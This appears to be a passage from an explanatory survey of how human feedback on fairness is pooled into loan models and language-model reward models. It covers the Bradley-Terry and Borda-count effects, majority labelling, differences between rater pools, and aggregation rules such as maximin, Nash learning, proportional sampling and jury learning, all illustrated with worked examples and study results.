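| "Fair" and "unfair" marks | +0.1, then +1.7 | −3.6, then +1.8 | +0.2, then +1.9 |
| "Unfair" marks only | +1.6, then +1.6 | +5.5, then +4.3 | +0.2, then +2.3 |
| Marks and weights | +0.1, then +1.7 | −3.9, then +2.0 | −5.8, then +1.0 |

In the later analysis, all nine ratios improved, but only by 2% on average. The age ratio, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.47. In the earlier analysis, three of the nine got worse, so effects this small seem to depend on details of the analysis. The version with only "unfair" marks looks the most dependable, since it improved every ratio in both analyses. It may have had more effect because a "fair" mark mostly teaches the model to do what it already does.

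Results on the other measures in the later analysis were mixed. The gap in true positive rates shrank in all nine cases, by 7% on average, and the average odds difference shrank in seven. But the gap in precision widened in seven of the nine, although it was small to begin with. This kind of trade-off is unsurprising given the impossibility theorems.

Accuracy fell in all three versions. The largest drop, from 66.59% to 64.95% (a relative fall of 2.47%), came when the researchers used only "unfair" marks. Some loss is to be expected, because the researchers measured accuracy against repayment records, while the marks were based on what people thought was fair.

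The personal models varied more than these averages suggest. About a quarter of participants gave feedback that worsened the parity ratio for gender, and most of them worsened it for marital status and age too. Some people's feedback improved none of the measures for any protected attribute. The researchers found no link between these results and participants' own age, gender or ethnicity, but with 58 people they could have missed one.

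The figures for personal models are also averages over all versions of each model, not results for the final version. Taka and colleagues retrained each person's model after every piece of feedback, and they averaged the measures because they varied so much between versions. If someone's feedback had moved a ratio steadily in one direction, this average would show only about half of the final change.

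### Letting people see the effect

Participants in the first study could not see how their feedback affected the model, so Taka and colleagues showed people these effects in the second study. Each of 66 people could mark any of 100 loan decisions as unfair or change the weights. The system then retrained that person's model and displayed its new accuracy, parity ratios and average odds differences. Participants could undo their last change. Afterwards, the researchers pooled everyone's feedback into one model, which no participant had seen.

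The pooled model did worse than the original model on most measures. With "unfair" marks alone, the parity ratio for gender fell from 0.85 to 0.83. With weights included, it fell to 0.78, which is below the four-fifths line, although the paper's text says it stayed above 0.8. Marital status was the main exception, as its ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.75 with marks alone.

Age had the largest change and the clearest difference between the pooled and personal models. The columns for personal models show the average change across participants. The last row gives the share of predictions that passed the researchers' test of counterfactual fairness.

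| Measure for age | Start | Pooled, marks only | Pooled, marks and weights | Personal, marks only | Personal, marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity ratio (higher is better) | 0.68 | −7.5% | −22.9% | −6.9% | −5.6% |
| Average odds difference (lower is better) | 0.34 | +13.3% | +23.8% | −5.1% | −6.8% |
| Predictions unchanged (higher is better) | 0.85 | −1.2% | +0.2% | +2.2% | +2.2% |

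The parity ratio fell for both kinds of model, but much further for the pooled model with weights, from 0.68 to 0.53. The average odds difference got worse in the pooled models and better in the personal ones. So a developer would conclude that feedback had made the personal models less fair on age if they looked only at the parity ratio, but fairer if they looked only at the average odds difference.

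The changes participants made to the weights may partly explain the large fall. On average, participants hardly changed the weight for age, but those who adjusted the weight for owning property more than doubled it. Older people are more likely to own property, so the increase could have favoured them even though participants were thinking about who could afford a loan.

People who saw the measures didn't consistently improve them. In the personal models, the average odds difference for gender was 5% to 6% worse on average, even though people could see it on the screen. The two studies can't show whether the display helped at all, because they used different training sets and the second started from a fairer model.

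### Why pooled and personal models diverged

Taka and colleagues point to repeated applications in the training data. They showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones, and the pooled data contained many copies of a few applications, possibly with opposite labels. Suppose seven people want an applicant accepted and three want her refused. If all ten judgements have equal weight, a model that fits them exactly gives her a 70% chance of acceptance, and the three are outvoted. When only one person judged an application, no other label contradicts theirs.

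Using only "unfair" marks hides disagreement even more. If three people mark a refusal unfair and 20 mark it fair, the developers add three copies labelled "accept" and discard the other 20 judgements. In the first study, everyone saw the same decisions, so the "unfair" marks on an application could never contradict each other, and the three people's judgement would have been used as if everyone had agreed.

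Another possible reason, in the second study, is that people were reacting to their own retrained models. Suppose one participant's earlier changes had made her model very generous to older applicants, and she then marked one of its acceptances as unfair to correct this. Her mark makes sense for her model, but in the pooled data it becomes one more reason to refuse an older applicant, even if the pooled model was never too generous to them.

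The averages also hide large differences between personal models. Taka and colleagues say that feedback affected personal models much more strongly than pooled ones, yet the average changes for personal models are often smaller. Both can be true if individual models changed a lot in opposite directions. For example, most people's feedback greatly improved the average odds difference for age, but a few people's made it much worse.

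Nobody seems to have tested these explanations separately, but other researchers could start with the data and code that Taka and colleagues released. They could keep one copy of each application, or give every participant the same total weight, and see whether the pooled model moves closer to the personal ones. No other team appears to have published a reanalysis or replicated any of the three experiments.

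### What the participants were trying to achieve

The measures in these experiments may not have matched the kind of fairness people were pursuing. In the second study, 40 of the 66 participants had chosen counterfactual or individual fairness as their standard, but the screen showed only measures for groups, so they could not directly see whether they were getting closer to it. When asked how they had checked fairness, 36 participants mentioned the parity ratio and 29 the average odds difference, but 35 said they had looked through applications and judged by intuition.

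Many participants may have been judging whether applicants could afford the loan. In the first study, more people changed the weight for owning a car than for any other attribute, and they usually lowered it. Those who changed the weight for income raised it to about four times its original value on average. Fewer than half changed the weight for gender, and fewer still changed it for age or marital status. Nakao and colleagues' participants also mentioned affordability more often than any other standard, at 26%, ahead of equality of opportunity at 16%. Someone who marks an acceptance unfair because the borrower will struggle to repay has given clear feedback, but it could raise or lower the parity ratio for gender.

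Marks on single decisions also give limited information about what standard a rater holds. In *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation Via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback From Non-expert Stakeholders*, Telukunta and Nadendla studied raters who can only agree or disagree with a decision. They found that these answers are enough to evaluate some group measures exactly, including calibration, but leave others uncertain, including equal true positive rates. Luo and colleagues argue that asking people to judge or relabel single predictions restricts them to existing measures, because researchers interpret the answers through those measures.

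If a model retrained on one person's feedback scores worse on a chosen measure, that does not mean the feedback was bad. Taka and colleagues acknowledge that "bad" depends on the measure, but they also suggest ignoring some people's feedback to protect the model.

The raters also had only 20 minutes, and Taka and colleagues now recommend at least an hour. All three experiments were about loans, and none of the participants were affected by the decisions. The results show that small amounts of feedback can move a loan model in either direction, but they don't reliably show how far feedback would move it or what people would choose with more time.

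### Correcting the reasons for a decision

*FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that lets people object to the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. In one example, a model refuses a loan to a female biology student partly because she is a woman. A bank employee agrees with the refusal because the student has no job and too little capital, but rejects gender as a reason.

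FairCaipi shows the user the application with the model's least certain decision. If the decision is wrong, the user corrects the label. If it is right, the system shows how much each attribute pushed the decision towards approval or refusal. The user then checks whether being a woman counted towards a refusal, or being a man towards an approval. If so, the system adds the application to the training data, along with a copy that has the same decision but the opposite gender. Because the two versions differ only in gender, training on both should make the model rely less on it.

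Heidrich and colleagues tested this on 1,000 German loan records with a simulated user, which corrected about 35 decisions and 30 explanations over 100 rounds. The average odds difference fell from 0.157 to 0.091 in absolute value, and the gap in selection rates fell from 0.089 to 0.045. Accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. A standard method that reweights the training data eliminated the gap in selection rates but slightly worsened the average odds difference, to 0.182.

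These gains probably overstate what real raters would achieve. The simulated user had the correct label for every application and applied the same definition of bias every time, while real raters can tire and disagree with one another. The model also learned from 100 additional labelled applications, which could explain some of the improvement. The test set had only 300 applications, so the rise in accuracy amounts to about nine more correct decisions.

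The definition of bias also assumes a particular standard of fairness. The system treats gender as a bad reason when it counts against a woman or in favour of a man, but not when it counts in favour of a woman. It is designed to warn users when their corrections worsen the fairness measures, which Heidrich and colleagues describe as detecting human bias. But a user who sincerely prefers a different standard would get the same warning.

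Swapping gender does not directly address other attributes that differ between men and women, and Heidrich and colleagues expect their method to fail when bias works through such attributes. The same problem would arise if differences in years as a customer caused the nationality gap. The system could add a copy of every foreigner's application with the nationality changed to citizen, but each copy would still show the same short history with the bank.

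## How pooling comparisons hides disagreement

When Taka and colleagues pooled labels on loan decisions, people who disagreed left opposite labels on the same application, which made their disagreement visible in the data. Developers of language models often show each pair of responses to only one rater, so two raters with opposite standards may never contradict each other on the same pair. Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices still settles their disagreement, even if nobody has decided how to settle it.

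### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links comparisons to scores. It gives each response a score r, also called its reward, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between two scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers adjust the scores until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, fitting the scores to that pair alone puts A ahead by 1.

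The formula gives the same fit whether every rater picks A 73% of the time, or 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the first case, the raters share a standard and apply it inconsistently. In the second, they have two standards, and the formula treats the smaller group's choices as noise.

The developers then train the language model itself. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, write this step as a search for the model that maximises

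average reward − τ × KL

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from the original, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The smaller τ is, the more probability the model gives the highest-scoring response.

### Sixty raters against forty

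Suppose a chatbot helps moderate a forum, and 100 raters compare three policies for comments that stereotype a group. Policy A deletes them, B hides them behind a warning, and C leaves them up. Sixty raters rank the policies A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Each rater compares every pair once.

Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and all 100 prefer B to C. That gives A 120 wins, B 140 and C 40. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though most of the raters prefer A to B.

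| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores could reproduce all three results. A beats B and C by the same margin, so B and C would need equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C. The fitted scores are a compromise that puts B above A, even though the majority prefers A.

Training the language model can then magnify a small lead. If the original chatbot followed each policy equally often and τ were 1, the trained chatbot would follow B 51% of the time and A 38%. If τ were 0.1, it would follow B about 95% of the time, leaving about 5% for the other policies, including the one that most raters preferred.

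Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. Under certain conditions, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. At the best fit, the formula predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually got. An option with a higher score has better predicted odds against every opponent, so it must have more wins in total.

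The proof assumes that:

- the developers have unlimited comparisons;
- every pair is equally likely to come up;
- the model can give any option any score;
- the model doesn't know which rater made which choice.

Usually only the last of these holds in practice. Data are limited, some kinds of response come up more often than others, and a neural network tends to give similar responses similar scores. The Borda count therefore approximates what a real reward model learns. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

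B may be the better compromise, since 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But if the developers wanted the policy that most raters prefer, training has failed to produce it. The result also depends on C, which every rater thinks is worse than B. If the developers had left C out, A would have won by 60 to 40.

An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with a voting rule like this even when they mean to stay neutral. Other rules would produce different results, and raters can also benefit under the Borda count by misreporting their rankings.

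### The choice of pairs

In the moderation example, B wins only because the developers compare A with B less than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. If they compared A with B exactly twice as often, A and B would get equal scores, and if they did so more often than that, A would win. The result would change without any rater changing her mind, and the developers may have had no view about which policy should win.

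The choice of pairs matters even more when majorities form a cycle. Pásztor and colleagues describe three groups of raters who rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If the groups are the same size, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The options tie if every pair is compared equally often. But if the data contain no comparisons of A with C, A gets the highest score. If the comparisons of A with B are missing instead, B gets the highest score, and if those of B with C are missing, C does.

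Developers seldom choose pairs with such effects in mind. Which pairs raters see depends partly on what the model that writes the responses tends to produce, so raters seldom have the chance to choose a kind of response that it rarely writes.

### How much people care

A comparison records which response a rater preferred but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to US colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority need that information to afford college. If the developers train on everyone's choices, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the rest.

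More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose half of raters prefer response A and half prefer B. Those who prefer B might gain 3 points from it while the others lose 1, or they might gain 1 while the others lose 3. B is better on average in the first case and worse in the second, but the raters make the same choices in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this example to prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

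The Borda count can go against both the majority and the average benefit. In another of their examples, 60% of people prefer A to B, and A's average benefit is 6 points compared with 2.8 for B, yet B gets the higher score. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky because people with the most extreme views would gain the most influence.

### What majority labels lose

Developers can also lose disagreement before they fit any scores, by reducing several raters' answers to one label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied this in HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and disagreed on almost half of the posts. On 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only on whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

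The crowdworkers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two of them disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, they often highlighted much the same words, and sometimes exactly the same ones. They seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

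The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT. One learned from majority labels and another from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 crowdworkers and averaged these outputs to make a prediction. The final column shows each classifier's average confidence when it misjudged a post that was borderline between hateful and offensive.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
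|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each crowdworker's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues blame majority voting for the 22-point drop in accuracy on disputed posts, but their results don't show this. The two classifiers that learned from dissenting votes did no better, and disputed posts may be harder to classify. Accuracy here also appears to mean agreement with the majority label, so a classifier that correctly predicted a dissenter's view would count as wrong.

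The results on confidence are more persuasive. A two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same majority label, so the labels don't directly show which posts people dispute. The classifier trained on them was the most confident of the three when it was wrong, which would make it harder for a moderator to know which decisions to check.

### Two pools of raters, one set of items

The choice of raters also affects the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The main analysis covered only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two pools gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one pool called a tie.

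Noise could produce a reversal rate that high. Suppose all four raters lean towards the same response in every comparison, but each independently picks the other one 18% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the two crowdworkers would then contradict the two experts in about 9% of the cases where both groups were unanimous, even though the pools had the same standards. Keswani and colleagues found error rates in this range in the kidney study. To separate the effect of expertise from noise, researchers would also need to know how often two pairs of experts contradict each other.

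The reversals had little effect on averages. When Jha ranked the six language models in the dataset by how often their responses won, both pools produced the same order. He calculated that with ten models, switching pools would probably have changed the order.

Jha suspects that reward models will pick up the differences between pools, because they learn from individual pairs, but he did not train one to test this. A reward model also generalises across many similar pairs, so random reversals could partly cancel too. A consistent difference, such as experts always objecting to a certain kind of stereotype, would not cancel.

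### When several answers are acceptable

Raters sometimes choose different responses even though they don't disagree. If the question is when Malaysia became independent, one response might give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A rater who has to pick one could find both acceptable.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept more than one response. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics, with three people judging the same three responses to each prompt. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people, so keeping only the most popular response would discard another that a majority also accepted.

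The 79% figure is weak evidence that people agreed about particular responses. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The finding that individuals often accept several responses doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to show that a forced choice would have left out some of their views.

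Chua and colleagues didn't train a model. A reward model can preserve more than one acceptable response, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives two responses similar scores if raters choose them about equally often. The danger is greater when developers train the language model with a small τ, because even a slightly higher score for one response can then make the model almost never produce the other.

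### Reward models trained on mixed standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how mixed standards affect a reward model, using comparisons of chatbot responses. Some labels favoured the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both kinds, without indicating which standard each label followed. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

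The reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness labels did so in 4%, and the one trained on both did so in 25%. The combined model correctly predicted which response people would find helpful 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the harmlessness model. Pooling therefore produced a reward model that matched neither set of labels, and a chatbot trained on it might still learn to give some of the harmful answers that were rejected in the harmlessness labels.

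The mixture was partly artificial. In the original data, prompts that invited harm mostly had harmlessness labels and ordinary prompts mostly had helpfulness labels, so a reward model could infer the standard from the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. Disagreement about fairness may resemble the altered data more closely, because two raters can apply different standards to the same prompt and its text doesn't indicate which standard each rater is using.

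The pooled data still showed signs of the conflict. The researchers trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each response. Unexplained differences accounted for much more of the variation in scores in the mixed data than in either separate set. Developers could use such a measure to find disagreement they had not recorded.

### What changed in trained language models

Unlike these experiments, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) measured the responses of a language model after training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

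The researchers used these ratings to train seven open language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their main method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more likely the model being trained is to write it than the original model is. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

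Ali and colleagues tested whether it matters who the raters are by training separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. The differences are small but statistically significant. These results go further than those of Lerner and colleagues, whose classifiers only predicted people's labels.

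A lower score doesn't mean that a group gave worse feedback. Black and conservative participants had been more likely to call a response emotionally aware, so they may have applied a different standard from the one GPT-4o-mini used to score every model. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. But Jha found that three other language-model judges agreed with crowdworkers about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with experts. A similar leaning in GPT-4o-mini could matter because the differences between groups are only 0.035 to 0.049.

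The differences could also come from the particular people in each group. All seven language models learned from the same groups of raters, so agreement among the models suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model, but not that another sample of men and women would produce the same difference. Only 138 participants were Black, and raters within every group often disagreed.

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. They trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and compared these models with the originals.

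| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Using every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using only the most common rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting suppresses. The poor result for unanimous ratings supports this less than it seems to, because raters were unanimous on only about 15% of responses, which gave the models much less to learn from.

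The number of ratings probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since averaging also leaves one rating per response and did nearly as well as using every rating. But majority voting works badly on a five-point scale with about three raters. If they answer 2, 3 and 5, no answer is the most common, and the researchers broke such ties at random. That may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater's rating. It might do better with more raters or fewer points on the scale.

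The rating scale also mattered. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. Some of that difference could come from having fewer ratings, and some from no longer knowing how strongly people felt.

These results are useful to a designer whose target is low toxicity, but they don't show that keeping every rating made the models fairer to people in the minority. A model can become less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard without moving closer to what the dissenting raters wanted. To test whether the models became fairer to those raters, the researchers would need to ask them to rate the new responses.

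## Rules for combining conflicting judgements

Instead of simply pooling raters' conflicting judgements, developers can choose a rule for combining them. The choice depends partly on why they consult raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, provide evidence about a moral or social fact, or have authority to decide on behalf of the wider public. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, developers can correct a rater's departure from it as a mistake, but if raters have authority, correcting an answer is more like changing a vote. The paper recommends deciding which role raters have separately for each aspect of a response. For example, a developer might treat raters as evidence on whether a response is accurate and as authorities on whether it is offensive.

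In the forum example, the winning policy depends on the rule. Sixty raters rank the policies A (delete), B (warn), C (leave up), and 40 rank them B, C, A. Simple pooling, which approximates a Borda count, puts B first.

### Pairwise majority

Majority rule uses the same comparisons but counts each pair of options separately. An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A wins. Removing C would not change the result. Nor would comparing one pair more often than another, as long as the votes on each pair are representative.

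The rule favours whatever most raters prefer, even if their preference is slight. If the same 60 raters disagree with the same 40 about every kind of stereotype, the 40 lose every time.

Majority rule can also fail to produce a winner. If three equal groups rank the policies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Voting theorists have proposed rules for ranking options in such cases. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many rivals each one beats, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' pairwise choices. With three equal groups, Copeland's rule ties all three policies and Kemeny's rule ties three rankings. But if the groups made up 40%, 35% and 25% of raters, Kemeny's rule would rank the policies A, B, C, overriding only the narrowest majority, which prefers C to A.

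*Differential Voting* (2026) proposes training objectives that approximate these rules, which developers could use in place of the usual Bradley-Terry fit. The experiments used synthetic data, so they don't show how the objectives would perform on real raters' judgements.

### Equal weight for each group

Another option is to give each group of raters the same total weight, whatever its size. If the 60 and the 40 count equally, they tie on A against B and on A against C, while everyone still prefers B to C. B then wins a Borda count, and majority rule leaves A and B tied.

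This protects small groups from large ones, but the result can depend on how the developers define the groups, even if no rater changes her mind. If they split the 40 into younger and older raters, two of the three groups prefer B to A. If they split the 60 instead, two of the three prefer A.

Small groups also make the result more sensitive to individuals. In a group of five, each rater has 100 times the weight of a rater in a group of 500, so one careless person can noticeably change the outcome. Lerner and colleagues' equal-weight ensemble had this problem because some of its groups were tiny. Of the tests described in this section, only the test of this ensemble used judgements of fairness. The others used material such as film rankings, writing styles and fact-checking notes.

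### Maximin

A maximin rule picks the option whose lowest score from any group is highest. For example, each rater could give 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her last.

| Policy | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B wins, and it would still win if the groups had 99 members and one.

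A language model doesn't have to follow the same policy every time, so it can do slightly better than B alone. If it followed A a third of the time and B the rest, both groups would average 1.33 points. But two people who posted the same comment could then get different treatment, which violates individual fairness.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*, without needing to know which group each rater belonged to. They chose the number of groups and gave each group its own reward model. They assigned each rater to the reward model that best predicted that rater's choices, retrained each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeated these steps until the groups stopped changing. They then trained the language model in rounds, each time finding the group whose reward model gave the language model the lowest average score and adjusting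 the language model to raise that score.

Their experiments show why a minority might need this protection. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposing preferences and trained a single reward model on everyone's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

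The evidence that maximin solves the problem is weaker. In one dataset, the smaller group's simulated preferences favoured the maximin model over the original model 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data. However, the maximin model seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so part of its advantage may come from balanced data. Its lead over a single-reward model that also had balanced data was 8 points for the same group, and 2 or 3 points in the other two datasets. With only 50 prompts in the test, leads of that size could easily be chance.

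In another experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can satisfy both of these preferences, but two standards of fairness may be incompatible, in which case even the best maximin compromise could leave every group dissatisfied.

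Maximin can also give a small, extreme group a veto. Suppose two more raters join the forum panel and form a third group. They score A and B at −10 and C at 2. The lowest scores are now −10 for A and B and 0 for C, so C wins even though the other 100 raters all prefer B to C. Developers could limit the range of scores or ignore very small groups, but ignoring small groups would also exclude some of the people maximin was meant to protect.

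Comparisons also don't put different groups' scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the smaller group's reward model would fit its choices equally well if 5 were subtracted from every score. That group would then always look worst off, and training would optimize for that group alone. Before developers can say who is worst off, they have to decide what counts as zero for each group.

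The method is also expensive. *MPO* (2025) notes that developers have to train several reward models and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

### Methods that learn from win rates

Majority rule is hard to apply directly to language models because few raters compare the same two responses. Nash learning from human feedback addresses this with a preference model, which predicts the share of raters who would prefer one response to another. Developers then train the language model so that no competing model could write responses that raters would prefer more than half the time. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a game theory concept. In this case, two models compete to write the preferred response, and the goal of training is an equilibrium where neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

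This method picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it picks A in the forum example (ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original model). In the cycle with three equal groups, it follows each policy a third of the time.

When the groups differ in size, the method doesn't follow each policy in proportion to its support. The table shows the result when 40% of raters rank the policies A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the alternative rule used in the last column.

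| Policy | Raters who rank it first | Nash learning | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| C | 25% | 30% | 25% |

Under Nash learning, each policy's probability equals the winning margin between the other two. A gets 50% because B beats C by 75 to 25, a margin of 50 points. B gets 20%, less than C, although more raters rank B first.

Kim and colleagues wanted a model that chooses each option roughly as often as raters rank it first. They point out that with a 51–49 split between two options, both ordinary RLHF and Nash learning produce a model that always chooses the more popular one, if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A few raters changing their minds could then completely reverse the model's behaviour. Other methods that protect minorities often require group labels, which developers may not have, so they used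 only the raters' comparisons.

Their rule gives each option a probability in proportion to its worst head-to-head result. Everyone who ranks an option first prefers it to every rival, so an option's worst result can't be lower than its share of first choices. In the forum example, the worst results are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, so the model would delete 60% of comments and put a warning on 40%. With many options, the worst results can add up to far more than 100%, and the probabilities then match the shares of first choices less closely. The researchers proved that no method based only on comparisons can guarantee an exact match.

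Proportionality can make recommendations less popular. Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. However, it gave every film a probability at least about half as large as its share of first choices, while the other two methods gave some films no probability. The benefit was less consistent in a language model trained on simulated preferences. For writing style, the lowest ratio of probability to support rose from 0.38 under direct preference optimisation to 0.50 under the proportional rule, but for level of expertise it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

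Randomising may be reasonable for film recommendations or a chatbot's choice of wording, but it is much harder to defend in decisions about people. A lender that randomly approved 60% of identical applicants because 60% of its raters favoured approval would reflect the raters' views accurately but treat equally qualified people differently.

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the need to randomise by having two models take turns in what economists call a Stackelberg game. A leader writes a response, and a follower, given that response, tries to write one that raters would prefer. The leader therefore learns to write whatever is hardest to beat. In the unequal cycle, it always picks A, which loses by at most 60 to 40, compared with 65 to 35 for B and 75 to 25 for C.

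The follower responds to A with C and, if the user asks again, responds to C with B. A user who keeps asking therefore sees all three options within three attempts. With groups of equal size, two attempts include the user's favourite 67% of the time, compared with 56% for two random draws under Nash learning. This helps someone who wants another draft, but not a loan applicant, who usually gets only one decision.

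The researchers also compared the methods on a small language model, using 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities, but not for fairness. The leader and the Nash model were evenly matched, and each beat a model trained by ordinary RLHF about 61% of the time. The follower beat the RLHF model 66% of the time, helped by having a first answer to improve on. A preference model judged these comparisons. Nash and Stackelberg learning both train models to win such comparisons, so the test suits them better than RLHF.

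### Predicting the range of views

Other methods predict how raters would disagree and let developers decide afterwards how to use the prediction. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning estimates a range of scores for each response. Developers can then rank responses by the middle of the range, or by the low end if they want to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike. In the jailbreak experiment, ranking by the low end made the reward model less likely to favour harmful responses.

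Suppose the forum's developers rank policies by the tenth percentile, the score that about 10% of raters fall at or below. On the 2-1-0 scale, it is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If only 5% of raters ranked A last, A's tenth percentile would be 2 and A would win. A group therefore needs a certain size to block an option, which makes this rule less open to a veto than maximin. But a low score could come from people the policy would harm or from people who clicked at random, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

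Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps track of who holds each view. As Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain in their survey *Beyond Consensus*, the model predicts each rater's vote from information about the text, the rater and her demographic group. Developers specify a jury, such as six women and six men, and use the jurors' predicted votes to reach a verdict. In the forum example, a jury with seven members of the larger group and five of the smaller would choose A over B by majority vote, while a jury with those numbers reversed would choose B.

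The developers still choose whose views prevail, but they have to write the choice down, and other people can object to it. The developers can also change the jury without collecting new feedback.

A jury's verdict is reliable only if its members' votes are predicted accurately, and those predictions may be least accurate for dissenters. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual raters' answers on 46 sets of rated texts, including several on hate speech. The algorithms made larger errors for raters who disagreed with others more often. On a 100-point scale, the mean squared error was about 250 higher for a rater one standard deviation above average in disagreement. If the typical error were 20 points, that would raise it to about 25. Having more ratings from a person made no significant difference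 to the size of the errors.

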